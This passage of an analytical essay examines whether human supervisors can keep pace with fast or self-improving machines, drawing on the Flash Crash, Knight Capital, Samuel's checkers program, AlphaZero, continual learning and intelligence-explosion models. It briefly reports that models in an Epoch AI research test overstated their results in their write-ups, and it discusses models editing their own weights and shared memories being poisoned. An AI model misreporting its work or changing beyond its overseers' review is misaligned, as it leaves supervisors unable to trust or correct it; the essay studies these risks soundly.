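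A supervisor can also compensate for delay by predicting, and Kunisch and Rodrigues's main result concerns a controller that does this. The controller runs a mathematical model alongside the real system and keeps adjusting it with measurements to estimate the present state. It then runs the model forward by the length of the delay, allowing for corrections already on their way, and chooses its next correction to suit the state it predicts for when that correction arrives. With a good model and a known delay, this can steady a system that no simple push could. Ship's pilots do something similar from experience when they begin a turn well before the ship has to be on its new course.

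In practice, prediction lets the supervisor tolerate a longer delay, but there is still a limit. Any inaccuracy in the estimate grows during the delay, just as the error itself does. If the estimate is initially off by 1% of the error, then after about seven doublings it is off by more than the entire original error. For an error that doubles every hour, prediction gives the supervisor several more hours, but far less than two days. Prediction also requires the system to keep behaving as the model describes, which a learning machine may not do.

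### The Flash Crash and the five-second pause

Financial markets offer the best real cases, because programs have traded there faster than people for many years and the exchanges record every transaction. On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered in little more than half an hour, in what traders call the Flash Crash. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, examines trading that day in the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. It also quotes at length from the joint report of the two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

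At 2:32 p.m. New York time, according to that report, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, regardless of price or time. Heavier trading therefore made it sell faster, even when the extra volume came from other people trying to get out. In thirteen minutes it sold about 35,000 contracts. By 2:45:28, standing orders to buy had fallen to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day.

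At that moment the exchange's own safeguard stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. It is designed to interrupt chains of stop orders, which are instructions to sell automatically if the price falls to a given level. Each sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. If a chain would carry the price beyond a set range, which for the E-mini was six index points, the system pauses trading. Traders can enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, and an auction then sets a new opening price. When trading resumed at 2:45:33, prices steadied, and by 3:08 the E-mini was almost back to its level before the drop. The fund's program was still selling when the recovery began and continued until 2:51, as the trade publication FOW reported in *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

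CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, argued that the pause let traders supply the missing orders, which led to the recovery. The company had an interest in this account, and a single episode cannot prove that prices would otherwise have kept falling, but the timing fits well. CME Group also disputed the role of the large seller, whose trades made up less than 5% of sales in the three and a half minutes before the low point. The fastest trading firms did not start the fall. In an earlier draft of their study, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues concluded that these firms made prices more volatile by the way they responded to the selling. In the published version, they found that the firms' pattern of trading stayed the same as prices fell. A program can thus contribute to a crash while behaving normally, which makes the problem harder for a supervisor to notice.

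The computer that stopped the market that afternoon applied a trigger and a pause length that people had chosen beforehand. The same arrangement might also suit AI systems. In the equation, the pause left the supervisor's speed unchanged but held the growth of the error at zero for five seconds, long enough for other traders and their programs to respond.

The five-second pause applied only to the E-mini, and many individual shares kept falling after it. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 prices. The committee that later advised regulators thought the pause had worked well, but according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, its members warned that five seconds might be too short if major news broke. Five seconds is too little time for a person to find out why a market is falling.

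### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital had no such automatic stop. The SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), describes what happened, though the firm neither admitted nor denied most of the findings. Knight was installing new software on the eight servers of its order router, which splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. A technician missed one server, which still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 the firm had moved the code that tracked when this function's orders were complete. When the market opened, a signal meant for the new software started the old function, which kept sending orders because it could no longer detect when they were complete.

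While processing 212 customer orders, the router made four million trades in 45 minutes, or about 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with unwanted positions worth more than $6.5 billion and lost over $460 million, about $10 million a minute. Ten months earlier, the firm had stayed in business after another software mistake cost it nearly $7.5 million. The August loss might have been about as large as that one if someone had disconnected the router within a minute.

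The firm lost time at each stage of control. Starting at 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent 97 emails that mentioned the router and an error. Knight therefore had the information that Wiener's patient lacks, but it had not designed the emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. At the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account, but the account mixed trades from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where the position came from. Their monitoring tool relied on people to watch it, did not display the limits they were meant to enforce, and fell behind when trading was heavy. Technicians then made the problem worse by removing the new software from the seven servers on which it worked, which activated the old function on those servers too.

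Knight's case supports premise 3, even though the router did not learn and its errors did not double. The harm grew at a roughly steady rate, as in Wiener's bottle factory, and people who could have shut the system down at any moment did not know soon enough what was wrong. The case gives much less support to premise 4, that nothing else closes the gap. The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. The SEC also found that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the event. Knight could have taken both precautions cheaply, despite the router's speed.

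### Price jumps faster than human reactions

Neil Johnson, a physicist then at the University of Miami, and his colleagues studied this problem in markets. In *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013), they argued that a new kind of behaviour, not just a faster version of the old one, can appear when a system speeds up and people lose the ability to intervene in real time. An earlier version of the paper, *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), describes the evidence. The researchers searched share prices from 2006 to 2011 for moves in which the price ticked in the same direction at least ten times in a row and changed by more than 0.8%, all within 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520, more than ten for every trading day.

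For comparison, they cited findings that a chess grandmaster takes about 650 milliseconds to realise that her king is in checkmate, and that in many activities a person needs about a second to notice something and react. The count of 18,520 is weak evidence by itself, because the cutoff of 1.5 seconds guaranteed that every event would be close to human reaction time or faster. The sizes of the events are better evidence. Among events that lasted more than a second, sizes followed a power law, a pattern in which each doubling of size makes an event rarer by the same factor, as they do in slower price movements. When the researchers included shorter and shorter events, the pattern no longer held.

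They interpreted this as a change from a market of people and machines to an "all-machine phase", and built a simple model of competing traders to explain it. Programs that must act within milliseconds have to be simple, so there are fewer possible strategies than traders. Many programs then follow the same strategy at the same moment and move the price together.

Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, studied similar events in the four most volatile months of the same period and found more ordinary causes. They blamed market regulations and the splitting of trade in each share among many exchanges. In particular, they blamed a type of order that an exchange carries out at once without checking for better prices elsewhere.

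Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, applied almost the same definition to 100 heavily traded US shares and counted 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021, but 444 of the 2021 events occurred in one share, American Airlines, on a single day of frantic buying. Often one jump in the quoted price accounted for most of an event, and the largest jumps tended to come with small volumes of trade. The gap between buying and selling prices also widened before the events began. They concluded that the usual cause is a brief shortage of standing orders. Traders cancel theirs, and the next order to buy or sell moves the price sharply. A person can start such an event as easily as a program can. The researchers lacked the complete record of orders and did not rule out other mechanisms, but their evidence counts against the idea that programs cause these events by reacting to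 one another and all trading in the same direction.

Their explanation also fits a finding that Johnson and his co-authors thought ominous. The ten shares with the most events all belonged to financial institutions, and the 2012 version suggests a hidden link with the banking crisis of those years. But buyers were nervous about bank shares at the time, which would have led them to cancel orders.

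Whichever explanation is right, nobody can step in during a price jump that lasts a fraction of a second. Most of these jumps, however, moved a single stock's price by only about 1%. Johnson's study documents thousands of events too fast for people to correct, but it doesn't show that people lost control of anything they needed to control at that speed. The 2012 paper itself notes that markets have no real-time controller and depend on well-chosen rules.

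### Harm that cannot be undone

In the delay condition, a steady system has an error that eventually returns to zero. The condition doesn't limit how large the error can grow before then, which is acceptable only if the system can recover from any state. The E-mini recovered within half an hour, and exchanges later cancelled some of the absurd trades in other securities. Knight had no comparable way to recover. It owned billions of dollars' worth of shares it had never meant to buy, and the losses drove it to the edge of bankruptcy, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

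Irreversible harm sets a second limit on the supervisor's delay T. If R is the time between the mistake and the point at which the harm becomes permanent, T must be shorter than R, however slowly the error grows. When an agent deletes a customer database at two in the morning, the error doesn't grow at all. But if the company has no copy, R is a few seconds, and no human supervisor can respond in that time. If the company keeps backups for thirty days, R is thirty days, and an engineer who reads the log at nine can restore the data.

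Permanent harm also rules out correction by trial and error, so the first response has to be right. Knight's technicians, by contrast, got their first correction wrong but could try again while the firm still had money. A careful supervisor facing permanent harm will want to understand more before acting, which lengthens the delay in the cases that leave the least time for it.

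## What changes when the machine learns

A supervisor can make up for delay by predicting, but only while the machine behaves as the supervisor expects. Suppose an error doubles every hour and any correction takes three hours to arrive. A supervisor who knows this can prepare a correction for an error eight times its current size. But if the machine has learned something that makes the error double every 40 minutes instead, the error grows almost 23-fold, and the prepared correction leaves nearly two thirds of it.

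A slow machine can cause the same trouble. A program might decide only ten loan applications a day, any of which a bank clerk could reverse the same afternoon. But if it adjusts its criteria every week based on repayments, and an audit of those criteria takes a month, the auditors will always report on a version the bank no longer uses. Premise 2 therefore depends on how long each version of the machine lasts and how long a person needs to study it, neither of which has much to do with how many tokens the machine processes per second.

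Wiener illustrated the value of an unchanging opponent with Napoleon's Italian campaign against the Austrians, in which Napoleon benefited from knowing how rigid their general, Wurmser, was. Chess players also study an opponent's past games, but they have to judge how much still applies, because old games matter less as chess theory develops. Someone who supervises a learning machine likewise has to judge how much last month's test results still apply.

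### Samuel's checkers program

According to Wiener, the checkers program needed 10 to 20 hours to outplay its programmer, Arthur Samuel. Samuel gave the time as 8 or 10 hours in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (July 1959).

The program looked several moves ahead and scored the positions it reached with a weighted sum. Samuel supplied a list of 38 features of a position, such as mobility, and the program used 16 of them at a time. He did not specify how much each feature mattered, or even whether it was good or bad. The program worked this out by playing against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. After each move, Alpha compared its earlier score for the previous position with the score it now got by looking ahead, and adjusted its weights to bring the two closer. Beta kept the same formula for a whole game. If Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's formula. If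 Alpha failed three times, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero to get it out of a dead end.

An average game had 68 moves, and about 20 of them changed Alpha's formula. At Samuel's usual limit of about half a minute a move, the formula changed roughly every two minutes. Anyone trying to work out how Alpha judged the board would have had about that long before their answer was out of date.

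In the first series of 28 games, at least 20 different features held the largest weight at some point, and two of them later regained it with their signs reversed. The program played extremely poorly in the first seven games. By the third group of seven, some fairly good amateurs found it "tricky but beatable", and by the end it was approaching the level of a better-than-average player. Samuel thought it learned surprisingly fast, but erratically.

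Some of the trouble came from the learning procedure itself. In early versions, Alpha compared a score from its old formula with one from its new formula, and the weights began to swing back and forth. Samuel likened this to the instability that long delays cause in an electrical feedback circuit. Bad play by an opponent also misled the program, and new features became dominant on too little evidence. After he made several changes, including introducing new features every 32 moves instead of every eight, the program learned much more steadily, though perhaps more slowly at first. A designer can therefore accept somewhat slower learning to make a machine change more predictably.

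Samuel also kept a good deal of control. He could switch the learning off and test the frozen program against recorded games by masters. If the learning went wrong, he could return the program to an earlier state by hand, as the mechanic does in Turing's proposal.

The program's lead over its programmer did not last either. Wiener later acknowledged in *God and Golem, Inc* that Samuel had been no expert at checkers and that, with some instruction and practice, he could beat the program again. Stronger players were less likely to lose to it. According to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, the program won a famous game against Robert Nealey in 1962. IBM described Nealey as one of the country's foremost players, but his tournament results did not justify this. He won the rematch with one win and five draws. In 1966 the two contenders for the world championship played four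 games each against the program and won all eight.

### What comes out of a machine

Samuel answered Wiener's article in *Science* in September 1960. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* quotes his argument that a machine is not a genie, that it has no will and that, contrary to Wiener, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". The longer extract in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* shows that he made an exception for the occasional malfunction. Samuel wrote that any intentions a machine seems to have are its programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" derived from them by the programmer's rules. He thought that anyone who believed otherwise must believe in magic or regard the human will as an illusion.

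Samuel's own program supports his view about aims, because it learned how to pursue the aim he gave it but had no means of choosing another. He had programmed it to always count having more pieces than the opponent as good, and learning could not change this. He explained in 1959 that if he had instead made having more pieces count as bad, the program would have played to lose its pieces, and learning would only have made it better at losing them.

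Wiener's argument did not require a machine with a will. In *God and Golem, Inc* he conceded that the designer had built in the machine's unexpected intelligence "in one sense", but argued that the designer need not have foreseen all of its new habits. If Samuel had foreseen them, he should have beaten his machine easily. Samuel's reply concerned where a machine's behaviour comes from, but control depends on whether the supervisor knows about that behaviour in time. Wiener had already written in 1960 that automatic programming removes from the designer's mind "an effective understanding of many of the stages" by which a machine reaches its conclusions. Samuel's account of 20 features reaching the top of the list at different times fits this description well.

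The reply is weaker still for today's systems, for a reason given in the introduction to Samuel's own paper. He described two ways to build a learning machine. One was to train a randomly connected network by reward and punishment, which he expected to lead eventually to general-purpose learning machines. The other was to design a highly organised system that could learn only certain specific things. He chose the second because the networks engineers could then build were far too small.

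Language models descend from the neural networks that Samuel set aside. Samuel could name each of his program's 38 features and read its weight. The developers of a language model choose the training examples, the method of adjustment and what to reward, but nobody decides what any one of its billions of weights should do. In a sense people still put everything into the model through the examples, but this no longer helps a supervisor predict its output.

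Samuel did not change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an abstract from 1962, he called the subject "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (1981), which comments on an earlier and more hopeful paper by Wiener, he described Wiener's later fears as "largely unjustified", since computers had done a great deal of good. Two decades without a disaster are some evidence for his view, but the main uses he named, storing and processing information, do not require a machine to learn. Samuel also observed that Wiener had been calm in 1952 partly because he expected computers to remain far simpler than the brain. By Samuel's account, computers had since grown in speed and complexity beyond anything Wiener could have foreseen, which removed that reason for calm.

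### Nine hours and 44 million games

The best-known case of fast learning is AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how it learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself. It began with the rules and a neural network with random weights. For any position, the network gave a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's result. Before each move in training, the program tried 800 continuations, favouring moves that did well. Training then adjusted the weights to bring the network's estimates closer to the actual results and its move probabilities closer to those produced by the search.

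| Game | Full training | Games of self-play | Time to overtake an earlier leading program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | 44 million | 4 hours |
| Shogi | 12 hours | 24 million | under 2 hours |
| Go | 34 hours | 21 million | 8 hours |

In chess, the earlier program was Stockfish, a computer chess champion. The fully trained AlphaZero played it 100 times, winning 28 games, drawing 72 and losing none. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 70 million, but what AlphaZero had learned more than made up for its slower search. It had also discovered the twelve most common human openings without being given them.

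AlphaZero played 44 million training games in nine hours, which is very little time for anyone hoping to follow what a machine is learning. A person who played ten games a day would need about 12,000 years to play that many. DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the games, and a single chip would have taken about five years. AlphaZero therefore learned quickly but had low sample efficiency. *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025) treats sample efficiency in game programs as a matter of how few training games they need. Samuel's program needed only a few dozen, though it was learning a simpler game to a much lower standard, and a person had already chosen the features.

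How long a machine takes to learn depends on both quantities. Roughly,

learning time = examples needed × time per example ÷ number of examples run at once.

Each of AlphaZero's chips finished a chess game about every 3.7 seconds. If each example took a day, as it might when a machine has to wait for a customer's reply or a laboratory culture, 44 million examples would take 24 years, even with 5,000 running at once. A machine that needed only 10,000 examples would finish in two days. Outside simulations, then, better sample efficiency could do more than faster chips to shorten the time a supervisor has.

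### Why chess suits fast learning

Silver and colleagues gave AlphaZero perfect knowledge of the rules. The program used them to work out the position each move would lead to, recognise when a game had ended and score it. So it could practise without a board or an opponent, and a lost game used only a little electricity.

Samuel had chosen checkers for similar reasons. He wanted an activity with a definite goal and definite, known rules, and he remarked that many economically important problems lack such rules. Wiener made the point with the croquet match in *Alice in Wonderland*. Nobody can learn a winning policy there because the hedgehogs used as balls keep unrolling and the Queen keeps changing the rules, so winning has no meaning.

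Many jobs fall somewhere between chess and the Queen's croquet. A machine that writes software can run its code against automatic tests thousands of times a day, which is fairly close to a game, at least if the tests capture what the customer wants. A machine that learned to run a hospital by trial and error would harm patients, and might wait months to find out whether a treatment had worked. It could practise in a simulation, but it would also learn the simulation's mistakes.

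AlphaZero's skill was also narrow. The researchers trained a separate network for each game, and *Learning to Play* (2026) explains that a network trained for shogi cannot play Go well. Although the method was general, anyone supervising the chess network could be confident that it would not suddenly become good at something else. People supervising a language model cannot have that confidence, because a single network handles many tasks.

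### Sudden gains and how far people can predict them

How sudden a machine's gain in ability seems depends partly on how often people check. AlphaZero went from random moves to beating Stockfish in four hours, passing through every level of human chess. Someone who checked once a day would have found a hopeless player one day and a superhuman one the next, but Silver and colleagues measured its strength at intervals throughout training, so they could follow the rise.

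The scoring method also matters. Suppose a task has 20 steps, the machine must get every one right, and each step has the same, independent chance of success. The machine's chance of completing the task is then its chance of success on one step raised to the 20th power.

| Success at each step | Success at the whole task |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

A machine that improved steadily at the single steps of a task would look useless at the whole task for a long time and then become competent within a short stretch of training. Testers could predict this by measuring the single steps. But they would have to know what the steps were, and in a real task the chances of success at each step are rarely equal or independent.

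A poorly chosen measure can even suggest that a program is getting worse when it is improving. In Samuel's first series, Alpha won three, six, five and two games in successive groups of seven. Its play kept improving, but it won fewer games by the end because Beta had been adopting its best formulas.

Prediction is therefore most reliable where people have a consistent measure of ability, as they had for chess and checkers, and apply it often. It is much less reliable for a general system that may acquire an ability nobody has thought to measure, and such abilities are the most likely to surprise a supervisor.

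### No single start

Developers train most current language models in separate runs, rather than starting them once and letting them keep learning on their own, so people can inspect the result after each run. AI systems that do AI research might shorten the time between models, but people could still examine each model before releasing it.

The weights stay fixed mainly for a technical reason. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) explains that models that keep adjusting their weights often suffer from catastrophic forgetting, in which learning new tasks makes them worse at old ones. This limitation helps supervisors, but it is not a deliberate safeguard and may not last.

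DeepMind tested each new version of AlphaGo Zero against the best one so far, and the new version took over only if it won by a margin of 55%. For its successor, AlphaZero, DeepMind dropped the test and updated a single network continually. This did no harm in a board game, but it shows that designers may treat a pause for testing as an engineering choice and skip it once the system learns well enough.

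In November 2026 Jiajun Fan and colleagues reported an experiment in which a language model changed its own weights without an ordinary training run. In the main test, described in *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights* (Faisal, 2026), the researchers gave a model with 27 billion weights access to those weights, its graded answers to mathematics problems and a means of running itself. Some of its answers had failed because it ran out of tokens before finishing them. The model identified an internal pattern that separated these answers from the finished ones and edited its weights to weaken that pattern. It then scored 6.6 percentage points higher on 490 problems it had not seen.

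In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, a commentary on the paper, Downes (2026) thought that people might one day cite the paper as a major turning point. He quoted its statement that the separation between training and use "is a limit of our tools, not a property of intelligence". The experiment weakens the assumption that weights change only when developers run a training procedure. But the model made its edits in separate sessions, and the researchers had fixed the test problems in advance, so they could compare the model before and after editing. A company that allowed such edits while customers were using the model would have to deliberately set up that comparison.

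### Learning while in use

If developers overcome forgetting and let models learn continually, a test result will stay valid for less time. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* says that a once-safe model could drift into unsafe behaviour, either because malicious users feed it harmful data or because it accidentally unlearns its safety training. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) points out that people could more easily steer a model towards false or harmful beliefs if it takes in new information rapidly.

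Some researchers are already training agents on records of the agents' own work. *Rethinking Continual Experience Internalization for Self-Evolving LLM Agents* (2026) examines why this can make agents worse over repeated rounds and how to make the process more stable. It also warns that a more stable process may reinforce bad habits if the records contain incorrect or unsafe patterns. Fixing the instability would therefore remove one limit on how long agents can usefully learn this way, but it would not ensure that they learn the right things.

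Agents that keep notes can also change while their weights stay fixed. *RADE* (2026) argues that people who ask for continual learning want several things at once. They want an assistant to remember a preference tomorrow, follow a new policy next week and keep the abilities that testers confirmed last month. Notes stored outside the model can handle the preferences and other recent facts. Supervisors can undo this kind of learning more easily, because they can correct or delete a note without retraining the model, which they cannot do with something the model has absorbed into billions of weights.

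*The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) found that an agent's behaviour can shift within a single session. Agents faced 400 safety threats, each at eight different points in a conversation, after varying numbers of ordinary tasks. They were least safe at the very beginning, and a few routine tasks made them substantially safer. Even a change for the better makes earlier tests less informative. Most safety tests present a threat at the start of a fresh session, so they measure how an agent behaves before it has done any work.

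*Routed Continual Learning* (2026) notes that agents that pool their experience in a shared memory may achieve things that none of them could achieve alone, including in security work. A false or malicious entry can also spread through that memory. The paper therefore recommends testing the combined system as well as the models in it, and recording where each stored item came from. Without that record, an engineer who sees an agent misbehave may not be able to tell which item to delete.

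## Whether improvement could run away

Samuel's program improved at checkers, but it didn't improve its own learning procedure. When it learned erratically, Samuel had to revise the procedure himself, and DeepMind's researchers did the same kind of work for AlphaZero. If machines took over that work, each improvement might come sooner than the last. The machine in Premise 2 would then change faster and faster, and a supervisor who kept up with it one year might fall behind the next.

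### Good's argument and a forecast from 1970

I. J. Good, a British mathematician, set out this idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. He concluded that there would be an "intelligence explosion" and that "the intelligence of man would be left far behind" (quoted in *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University). He added that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

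Good's definition guarantees that the machine will be a better designer than people are, but not that it can design something better than itself or that later gains will be as large as the first. Suppose the second machine is 10% better than the first, the third is 5% better than the second, and each later gain is half the previous one. The improvements never stop, but no machine in the series is more than about 21% better than the first.

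Five years later, in November 1970, *Life* magazine published a similar prediction with a timetable. It appeared in an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach quoted Marvin Minsky, a leading AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person would exist in three to eight years. The machine would then begin to "educate itself with fantastic speed", reach genius level in a few months and have incalculable powers a few months after that. Minsky later said Darrach had misquoted him, so the article is poor evidence of what he believed. Darrach also reported that many other researchers found the timetable too optimistic and said they would need fifteen years.

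Both dates passed without any such machine. Good had also thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. These failures are a reason to distrust predicted dates, but they are little evidence about whether the loop would work, because no machine reached the level at which the loop was supposed to start.

### The speed explosion

In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers distinguished Good's intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, in which faster machines design still faster machines in ever less time. Either could happen without the other. Each machine might design a more intelligent successor that thinks no faster, or engineers might make a machine of ordinary human ability run a thousand times faster without it ever having an idea that no person could have. Chalmers also identified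 an assumption that Good's argument needs but doesn't state, that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent machines.

Yudkowsky had given a very short version of the speed explosion in 1996, in *Staring into the Singularity*. Suppose engineers need two years to double the speed of computers. AI systems that are as capable as the engineers, and initially just as fast, then take over the work. Their first doubling takes two years. They now think twice as fast, so they do the next two years' work in one calendar year, and the two years' work after that in six months. The total is

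2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

The sum never passes four years because each doubling takes half the time that remains. After the first doubling two years remain, after the second one year, and after the third six months. An infinite number of doublings would therefore fit into four years.

Nothing physical can become infinitely fast, and Chalmers acknowledged that the known laws of physics would stop the process at some point. The sum also depends on the assumptions that all of the work speeds up when the designers do and that each doubling takes the same amount of work.

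### A wait that nobody can shorten

By Amdahl's law, the first assumption fails if the designers have to wait for factories or experiments. Suppose six months of the original two-year cycle are waiting of this kind and only the other eighteen months speed up. The cycles then take 2 years, 1.25 years, 0.875 years and so on, and the total time for n doublings is

0.5 × n + 3 × (1 − 1/2ⁿ) years.

The second part never exceeds three years, but the first grows by six months with every doubling, so the total has no limit.

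| Doublings | Speed compared with the start | Years with no waiting | Years with six months' waiting per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 times | 3 | 3.25 |
| 5 | 32 times | 3.9 | 5.4 |
| 10 | about 1,000 times | just under 4 | 8 |
| 20 | about 1 million times | just under 4 | 13 |

The speed now never becomes infinite. Growth is still very fast, with ten doublings taking eight years instead of the 20 they would take without feedback. By the twentieth doubling, though, each six-month wait would feel like about half a million years to the designers.

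*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that growth can reach infinity on a particular date only if the time between generations of machines shrinks towards zero. If each machine took six months to build and was a thousand times faster than its predecessor, speed would still be finite on every date. If the intervals shrink, speed can become infinite even when each generation adds only a fixed amount.

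The length of the shortest cycle matters more to a supervisor than whether the sum converges. In Yudkowsky's version, an inspector who needs three months to examine each new machine falls behind at the fifth doubling, which takes only six weeks. If each cycle includes a six-month wait, she always finishes before the next machine arrives. She still has to supervise a machine that may be a thousand times faster than the one she started with, but her findings apply to the version in use.

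Some researchers think the wait could shrink. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a loop in which AI systems improve only software, so they need no new factories. They would still have to run experiments and train models, but better algorithms have made both more efficient in the past and might keep doing so. If the six-month wait became 10% shorter in each cycle, the waits would total five years, and the whole series would again reach its end point, after eight years. But if the waits fell to a half, a third and then a quarter of their original length, and so on, the series would have no end point, because the sum of the waits would grow without limit, though very slowly.

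### When each improvement takes more work

The second assumption is doubtful because easy improvements tend to come first. If each doubling of speed took twice as much work as the one before, designers who had just doubled their speed would still need two years for the next doubling, so the doublings would never come faster.

Economists describe this with the returns to research effort, r, which is how many times the technology's performance doubles when the total effort put into it doubles. If AI systems do all the research, and the amount they can do grows in line with their own performance, then

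time for one doubling ÷ time for the previous doubling = 2^(1/r − 1).

When r is 1, every doubling takes the same amount of time. When r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, and when r is above 1, each takes less time. In Yudkowsky's version, each doubling takes half as long as the last, which corresponds to an r so large that later doublings are no harder than earlier ones.

*What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), published on 28 September 2026, applies this reasoning to present-day AI. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. According to Dong Jing (2026), who described the paper for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, it draws on historical data from three areas of AI research, where the central estimates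 of r run from about 1.2 to 1.9. If AI systems took over the research completely and r stayed in that range, progress could become ten times faster in about a year and a half, so that a year's progress at today's rate would take about five weeks.

At an r of 1.9, each doubling takes 72% as long as the one before, and the pace is ten times higher after seven doublings. At 1.2, each doubling takes 89% as long, and the same acceleration takes 20 doublings. The pace therefore depends heavily on where r falls within the range of estimates, and the loop would die out if r were only slightly below that range. The estimates also come from years when researchers had increasing computing power for their experiments. AI researchers sharing a fixed number of chips might get less out of each extra hour of work.

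The value of r in AI research alone may not determine whether improvement runs away. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* models an economy with many research sectors, in which advances in one sector can make research in others more productive and higher output can pay for more research. Both effects can offset diminishing returns.

The 2026 paper also relies on a different kind of speed from Yudkowsky's. His designers think faster, which increases serial speed. Chan, Winter and colleagues point out that only thousands of people now work on the most advanced AI systems, and that companies could add the equivalent of millions more by running copies of automated researchers in parallel. This would get more work done at once, but it does little to shorten a chain of experiments in which each depends on the result of the last.

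### How much AI research AI systems already do

Unlike the forecasters of 1970, researchers in 2026 have working systems to measure. Many of their measurements concern which tasks AI can do, and the results have changed quickly. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports figures that the September paper took from Anthropic. AI's share of the code approved at Anthropic rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development that AI did with only light human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

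Neither figure measures how fast research advances. By Amdahl's law, if AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the other 74% at their old pace, the company would finish a project only 1.35 times as fast. The true gain could be larger, because people also use AI for much of the remaining work, or smaller, if the 26% was mostly tasks that weren't holding up other work.

OpenAI has had one model do part of the work of building another. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that Sol did this post-training from fairly vague instructions. A runaway loop, however, would require the new model to be a better researcher than its maker, and Luna was smaller than Sol.

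The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measures the length of cybersecurity tasks that AI can complete by itself. Length in such tests normally means the time a human expert would need. Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, reports that this length had been doubling every eight months. By February, with newer models, the doubling time had fallen to under five months, and the strongest models since then were improving faster still. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, drew on the institute's work on 30 November 2026 when he told a parliamentary committee that the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point" as AI moved towards systems that could build themselves.

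Task length nearly triples in a year if it doubles every eight months, and grows more than fivefold if it doubles every five. A self-improvement loop would produce a marked acceleration like this, but so would spending more on training or training models specifically on cybersecurity. The institute measured the length of the tasks, not how fast models did them or how much they helped build their successors. Burnham's warning about systems that build themselves therefore needs other evidence.

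### Tests of invention

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested more directly whether models can make research discoveries by asking them to invent a new training technique (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The technique had to improve performance as much as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recently published method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models had never seen the paper describing it and did not have to rediscover the same method. They could run experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

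The best attempt, by GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but didn't fully solve the task. They already knew the human method, so their scores are weaker evidence that models can invent new methods.

This is a much better test of research ability than counting lines of code, but it compares the models with a single successful method. Many ideas that human researchers try must also fail, and Epoch did not give a group of people the same problem and budget. The result shows that these models could not reliably match a good published discovery, but not that they were worse than a typical researcher. A company with a large budget can also let AI systems try thousands of ideas and keep the few that work.

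*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) reports a related difficulty from two case studies. Researchers gave agents questions from projects not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Part of the task was deciding what would count as a convincing answer, which is settled in advance in most tests of AI.

### Whether progress has become faster

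METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the pace of progress. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, a team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff examined Anthropic's internal test scores and training data and interviewed about 15 employees. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests that have checkable answers.

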